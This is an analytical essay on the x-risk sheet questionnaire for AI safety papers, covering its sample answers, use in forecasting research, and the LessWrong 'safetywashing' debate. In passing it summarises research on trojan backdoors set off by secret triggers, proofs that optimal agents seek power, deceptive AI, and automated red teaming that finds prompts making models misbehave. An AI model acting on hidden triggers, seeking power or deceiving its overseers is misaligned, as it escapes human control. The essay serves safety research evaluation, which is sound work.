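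Hendrycks and Mazeika also tick box 8, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, takes more computing and is harder to implement. They acknowledge that most image classifiers in real use do without it. Yet in question 9 the same drawbacks count in the paper's favor, because a method that makes a classifier harder to attack while reducing its accuracy improves safety more than capability. They hope companies will decide that the extra security is worth the drawbacks.

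For question 10, they report that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models. They leave boxes 11 and 12 empty on the grounds that this was a one-off gain and not part of the paper. Boxes 13 and 14 are empty too.

The answers to questions 8 and 9 are consistent, because question 8 is about whether anyone will use the method and question 9 is about what it does to a model. But the more capability a method gives up, the better it looks in question 9 and the worse in question 8. The only way to do well in both is to leave capability and cost almost unchanged. This is possible in some fields, such as anomaly detection, where, according to Hendrycks, most research extracts a better anomaly score from a fixed model and leaves its other abilities unchanged.

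A more serious problem with counting lost accuracy in a paper's favour is that it can improve a model's safety-capabilities ratio without making the model any safer. In the invented example about this ratio, model D had the best score, 1.25. Model A would match it if its capability fell from 50 to 40 and its safety stayed at 50. Adversarial training is better than that because it does make classifiers harder to attack, and this gain is the reason to approve of it despite the lost accuracy.

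### The other four papers

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* introduces 25 text adventure games in which people have labelled actions as moral or immoral, along with a method for making agents behave better in them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* trains detectors on varied real anomalies so that they also recognise new kinds. *Neural Cleanse* addresses trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in a model that otherwise seems normal. Its method reconstructs a working trigger and then trains the behaviour out. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves mathematically that, in a standard model of decision making, the best strategies tend to involve gaining power and keeping options open.

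| Paper | Boxes ticked | Drawback given in question 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 6, 8 | Other research on the technique has improved language models |
| Jiminy Cricket | 6 | The project made text generation more efficient |
| Outlier Exposure | 13 | Totalitarian regimes could use anomaly detection; it might also lead to better training methods |
| Neural Cleanse | 7 | Armies might trust AI more and use it in weapons |
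| Optimal Policies | 8 | "N/A" |

That makes six ticks out of a possible forty, with only one in the second part. Hendrycks and Mazeika chose papers that they believe reduce existential risk, so few ticks are expected. But a newcomer would have learned more if the examples had included a paper that does badly. Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote two of the five papers, Jiminy Cricket and Outlier Exposure. The other three sheets describe other people's work, and an outsider can only guess at the answer to question 1, which is about intentions.

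Several of the ticks are debatable. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika tick box 6 for Jiminy Cricket because people labelled all the scenes and can therefore avoid the harmful actions. That shows a human-level AI would probably know which actions are wrong, but the games test whether it would avoid them. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly acknowledge this when they add that improving behaviour in the games would be useful anyway.

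Box 7 is harder to follow. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it empty for Jiminy Cricket, although people labelled the games by hand, because the finished methods do not depend on human reliability while they are running. They ticked it for Neural Cleanse without giving a reason. Perhaps they were thinking of the small set of examples known to be clean, which somebody must supply. If so, they held Neural Cleanse to a stricter standard than Jiminy Cricket. The more lenient standard is better, since nearly all machine learning needs some human labels and a box that everyone ticks would be useless.

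Leaving box 5 empty for Optimal Policies is defensible, even though the paper has no experiments and one of the question's conditions is the lack of a demonstration on leading-edge models. A proof doesn't need an experiment to be true, and Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the question mainly to mark down untested solutions, while Optimal Policies only identifies a problem. They also describe the paper's assumptions as weak. A critic could answer that the theorems concern perfectly optimal agents, which real training doesn't produce, and this objection deserved a sentence in question 15.

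The tick in box 13 for Outlier Exposure is a fair concession, because people differ in how well they spot odd patterns. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that machines could far surpass people at this, for instance when looking for intruders across large computer networks. That is a good answer to question 6, but it doesn't show that the skill wouldn't improve with general intelligence. The plot of image classifiers in the body of their paper is better evidence of that.

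### What the questions bring out

The answers to question 10 are the most interesting. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that Outlier Exposure could entrench a dictatorship, which an ordinary paper on anomaly detection would be unlikely to mention, but they judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. They also give reasons for this judgment in the case of Neural Cleanse: armies would have strong incentives to build AI weapons with or without trojan detectors, and the detectors would make it harder for an enemy to take control of an AI system.

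Neither of these dangers leads to a tick, because boxes 11 to 14 are all about capability. A paper that directly helped a dictator could have no ticks in the second part. A reader who only glances at the boxes would miss the most serious drawbacks the authors named.

The "N/A" for Optimal Policies is disappointing, since the question is how the work could do harm, not whether it could. Somebody might use a precise account of power to build an agent that seeks it, for example. A theorem about idealised agents is of little practical help to engineers, though, and readers would learn nothing from a far-fetched danger invented to fill the space. A sentence explaining this would still have been better than "N/A".

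Read literally, Question 12 covers almost everything. Outlier Exposure is about a kind of classification, and the Jiminy Cricket games are used to train agents in sequential decision making. Question 12 lists both, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't tick the box for any of the five papers. It also lists efficiency, and the Jiminy Cricket team modified a popular software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, would generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that this "contributes to general capabilities research" but leave the box empty because the change was minor and other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

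Their judgement about the software is reasonable. If every small convenience counted, the box would no longer separate a safety paper from a new method for training larger models. The long list also stops authors from defining "capability" so narrowly that their own work falls outside it. But the question covers only whether the work helps, not how much, so each author has to decide how large a contribution must be to count.

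Authors can then explain their decision in question 15. In three of the five sheets, Hendrycks and Mazeika use it to defend leaving box 12 unchecked. For Outlier Exposure, the worry is active learning, in which a model's uncertainty helps determine which examples it learns from next. They reply that there has been little crossover so far. An author who wants the form to show no problems can explain away nearly anything this way. But without question 15, authors could only answer yes or no to questions that often have no clear answer, and a reader can at least dispute a written excuse.

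A less obvious bias comes from what authors count as their work. In question 4 they describe what the whole "research direction" could achieve, and in questions 1 and 9 Hendrycks and Mazeika let them discuss a "line of work", but boxes 11 and 12 apply to the paper alone. So adversarial training gets credit for the robust proxies that later researchers may build, but no tick for the better language models that other researchers have already built. Authors cannot control what others do with an idea, which is a reason to leave out later harms, but it is equally a reason to leave out later benefits.

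The form also has no place for a probability or the size of an effect. For Neural Cleanse, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that there is "at least some chance" that work on today's trojans will help with future systems, which could mean 1 percent or 60. Two papers could have the same boxes ticked and similar written answers even if one was a thousand times more valuable. Hendrycks and Mazeika were probably right not to ask for a probability of preventing extinction, since authors would have had to make one up and readers might have taken it seriously.

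Researchers can, however, measure the effect on today's models. Question 9 is the natural place for the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend in the body of the paper, but it requires only a written case, and none of the five sample answers contains a number. For the experimental papers, readers can look for these measurements in the results printed with the sheet. Optimal Policies has no experiments, so it has no such results.

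## How the sheet has been used and criticised

Within weeks of proposing the form, Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for new work they had co-written. In one of these papers, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments, such as when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen. They let language models read only news from before each outcome and scored the predictions. The best model answered 65 percent of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92 percent for the combined forecasts of the human crowd and 50 percent for guessing.

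The team, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, argue in the sheet that their work could improve safety indirectly, because better forecasts could help political leaders avoid a conflict that would speed up the building of AI weapons. In answer to question 10, on how the work might do harm, they quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence".

They tick boxes 12 and 14, which are blank in all five original examples. They tick box 12 because the work helps research on general prediction, and therefore on planning. For box 14, they explain that the work advances the study of narrow AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika had not read the question this literally in their five examples. Readers therefore can't safely compare the boxes on two sheets, even when the same people filled them in.

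The answer to question 9 is better. Zou and colleagues call the relation between forecasting and general capabilities unclear, and they advise researchers to engineer better forecasting systems instead of improving the underlying models. They suggest that safety researchers stop working on the problem if capabilities externalities prove hard to avoid even then, and few researchers name in advance a finding that should end their project.

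### Testing the stop condition

The condition concerns how forecasting research affects general capability. Most of the later evidence concerns the reverse effect, and it shows that general capability helps a great deal with forecasting.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of the results, the choice of underlying model matters most, and frontier models gain about 0.9 points a month on the tournament's scale. Bot makers can raise scores further with a scaffold, a program that leads the model through searches, notes and checks. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points, as much as plain models gain in six to twelve months.

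Most progress in forecasting would have come by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to achieve more than that, but good engineering seems to produce the same forecasts about nine months earlier.

Zou and colleagues left box 13 empty because, in people, IQ predicts forecasting ability only moderately, and hardly at all at the extremes. But a correlation usually shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar, as people at one extreme of IQ are. Language models differ from one another much more, so an effect that is hard to see among clever people can be obvious among models.

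AI forecasting improved quickly. In 2022 the median Metaculus forecast was that AI would come close to human level on the paper's questions in 2026, according to a comment under the team's announcement, *Forecasting world events with neural nets*. In September 2024 expert forecasters still beat the best language model on ForecastBench, the test introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). By the summer of 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* rated the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart. People had taken the first two places in the latest Metaculus Cup, and a bot had come third.

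Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on one of the bots, FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced the bot and reported that it got 87.7 percent of 177 past questions right, against 87.0 percent for the Metaculus crowd. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* objected that search engines may not reliably filter out later news, so the bot could have seen some of the answers.

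The forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine was built with the kind of engineering that the 2022 sheet recommended. Phan and colleagues wrote instructions that have OpenAI's GPT-4o search for articles, weigh the reasons on each side and check its own estimate. They did not train a model, so GPT-4o's general abilities stayed the same. Yet they hoped that companies would quickly integrate such bots into frontier models. Their announcement discusses several drawbacks, including users' excessive trust in machines and the neglect of tail risks, but it does not discuss capabilities externalities. Two years earlier, those had been a possible reason to abandon the whole line of work.

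Scaffolds may have side effects too. An Astral Codex Ten article describes asking one commercial bot whether colds would halve by 2040. The bot divided the work among several agents and cited 212 sources within five minutes. A program that can do this would be useful for many kinds of research.

None of this shows that the externalities are hard to avoid. A direct test would be to train a model on forecasting questions and compare its scores in mathematics, coding and planning before and after. Even a clear result might not settle the matter, because Zou and colleagues never said what counts as too difficult.

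A simpler reason for safety researchers to stop working on forecasting is that it has become a business. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to consider how neglected a problem is, and a problem this profitable will attract enough people to work on it.

### The argument under Scholl's post

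The forecasting sheet was also the test case in an early dispute about the x-risk sheet format. Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in the LessWrong post *Safetywashing*. His example was a company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

Hendrycks replied that this was why he and Mazeika had introduced x-risk sheets. Researchers who claim to reduce existential risk would have to explain their thinking and collect evidence that they were not just advancing capabilities. As an example, he linked to the forecasting paper, which his group had posted the day before.

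A commenter called Bird Concept compared the sheet to a safety questionnaire that psychology students had to complete before running a study. As an undergraduate, Bird Concept had seen most students do what they had always intended, then bend their answers to fit just before the deadline. Bird Concept quoted the forecasting sheet's first answer, about helping leaders in "an increasingly complex modern world", and argued that almost any AI paper could claim to help at that level of abstraction. Bird Concept had also spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, but stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. Bird Concept argued that if many researchers used the form, those with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, and safetywashing would increase.

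Thomas Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks and posted as TW123, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but he thought they would exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness more. Without the sheet, the forecasting team would still have told funders that their paper was relevant to safety, but Bird Concept would have had no written explanation to judge unconvincing. Researchers who fill in a sheet commit to one explanation that they can't adjust for each audience and that critics can challenge point by point. Woodside said he would be "a bit worried" if every conference included the form. He preferred to require it only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want safety funding.

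Bird Concept was right about the first answer, but that answer is the vaguest part of the sheet. Under question 15, Zou and colleagues give more than a page to the ways forecasting could fail or do harm, which they would not have done if they only wanted to get through a form. Tournaments refine the odds of events that people are already thinking about, but noticing a danger that nearly everyone ignores may be more valuable. Nobody can hold a tournament on very rare catastrophes, because the organisers would wait centuries to learn who was right. Leaders might put off a decision until they have a reliable forecast, or treat a 3 percent chance as zero.

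The stop condition also supports Woodside's argument, because an outsider can check a claim like this years later. However, his argument depends on someone checking and on the authors taking notice. Bird Concept criticised the sheet in public, but the version that Zou and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still has the sentence Bird Concept quoted. The authors may have had no reason to change it, since, as Woodside pointed out, Bird Concept had never said exactly what was wrong with it.

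Woodside's restriction would exempt researchers who have nothing to say about safety. Those still filling in the form would be people who want safety funding, and they have the strongest motive to exaggerate. But they would exaggerate in a grant application anyway, and a published sheet at least lets people other than the funder see the claims. Woodside's argument is therefore stronger for this smaller group, while Bird Concept's is stronger about a rule covering every paper, which Woodside came close to conceding.

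Another commenter, MathiasKB, worried about sincere people fooling themselves. He had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, with only a strained account of how this would make AI safer, and he had met many others who justified their work by its indirect benefits. Woodside answered that indirect effects are often very large, citing a billionaire who came to fund AI safety research by starting a cryptocurrency exchange. He presumably meant Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed four months later. The form's third question, on diffuse effects, invites similar accounts, and authors will usually describe good outcomes.

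### Prizes and later sheets

The organisers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained well how the work related to existential risk from AI. The requirement was looser than the sheet's fifteen questions, since an analysis only had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. A prize avoids part of the problem Bird Concept raised, because authors with nothing to say don't have to enter and the judges have to read the entries.

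Besides the five original examples, at least seven papers from 2022 to 2024 include answers to the form's questions. Four came from Hendrycks's group: the forecasting paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), *HarmBench* (2024) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Three came from outside it: *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Hou and Green's *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). There may be more, since the sheets are in appendices and easy to miss. Two of the outside papers appeared within four months of the workshop's September deadline, so the prize money may have prompted them.

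The 2022 paper has also been used by people who did not need the questionnaire. For example, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, includes the paper among its sources after it was found by following citations.

The group's later sheets vary in quality. Representation engineering means finding the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and then adjusting them. *Representation Engineering* uses the 2022 paper's vocabulary unusually well, explaining that reading these patterns reduces exposure to a model's harmful goals while adjusting them reduces the hazard. It also gives a good answer to question 10, that people might become less worried about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI. But the final question, question 15, is open-ended, which leaves room for advertising as well as doubts, and the paper fills much of it with a history of alignment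 research that presents the group as the first to make comprehensive progress on two of the field's main problems.

*HarmBench* tests automated red teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Its sheet refers to a measurement, which none of the five original examples did. The team trained a model to resist such attacks and report that this did not significantly lower its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. This result is relevant to question 8, about whether a safety method reduces capability too much for anyone to adopt it.

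The sheet in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which covers knowledge useful for building weapons, came from the group that designed the form but is more perfunctory. Question 4 asks for a future scenario, and the paper answers that the work directly reduces the risk of people misusing language models to develop weapons of mass destruction. That names a danger without describing a scenario. For question 3, on background factors, it lists a reduction in cyberattacks by unskilled attackers, which belongs under direct effects. These answers are closer to what Bird Concept predicted.

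Hou and Green's answers are the longest of any outside user's and the hardest to test. Their paper argues that AI must fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world at once, and uses social media moderation as its example. On the sheet, they write that the paper directly addresses existential risk by clarifying what any real solution would need. Under the next question, they write that its main effect is diffuse. A critic could hardly prove either claim wrong. The sheet works badly for a conceptual paper like this, because a framework can be relevant to every AI risk without making any of them larger or smaller.

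*The Expertise Problem* is about learning from people who know different amounts about a task. In the first answer on the sheet in its appendix, the paper acknowledges that the work may "generically improve our capability to train ML models using human feedback". Hendrycks and Mazeika had singled out training on human preferences as safety research that tends to raise capabilities, so this is the kind of paper that ought to have a sheet.

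*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes catching a model's errors by looking for contradictions, which a person can do without knowing the right answer. For instance, a model's probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100 percent. The paper's sheet has the shortest answer to question 9, which asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper."

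If so, a concern about externalities changed what these researchers published, although they may have had that concern before they saw the form. Readers can't see what the team removed, but another appendix still describes a test in which the team told models to consider the opposite of each question before answering. For GPT-4, the share of serious contradictions between a forecast and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. That looks like a small capabilities idea, though GPT-4 also became less consistent on two other tests, so the trick is hardly a general improvement. Woodside had hoped for challenges of this kind, and readers can make this one only because the team wrote down such a definite claim.

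The team also tick box 7, on dependence on human reliability, because people wrote most of the tests. The *HarmBench* team tick it for a similar reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika had left that box empty for Jiminy Cricket, even though people labelled its games by hand. Both later teams were stricter than the original example, which does not fit Bird Concept's description of people skewing their answers in their own favour. This inconsistency is another reason not to compare papers by counting their ticks.

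### Statements and checklists

NeurIPS had already tried asking every author about the consequences of their research. In 2020 the organisers required a statement of each paper's broader impact. A year later they made the statement optional and narrowed it to negative effects on society. They also gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines, and introduced ethics reviews that could lead to a paper's rejection. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) describes these changes and analyses 231 impact statements and the conference's public ethics reviews.

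Because the organisers made these changes together, comparing the two years can't isolate the effect of the checklist. But the new rules give reviewers the power to act on a bad answer, which they lack with an x-risk sheet. Authors who attach a sheet voluntarily risk nothing worse than a critical comment. The narrower statement is also closer to question 10 than to question 1. Authors hardly need a rule to make them describe the benefits of their own work, so a conference that wanted only part of the form could reasonably start with question 10.

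A conference could also require authors to report how strongly any new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities, as Ren and colleagues recommend. A reviewer can check a correlation more easily than a story about preventing a war, but the correlation covers much less than the sheet does.
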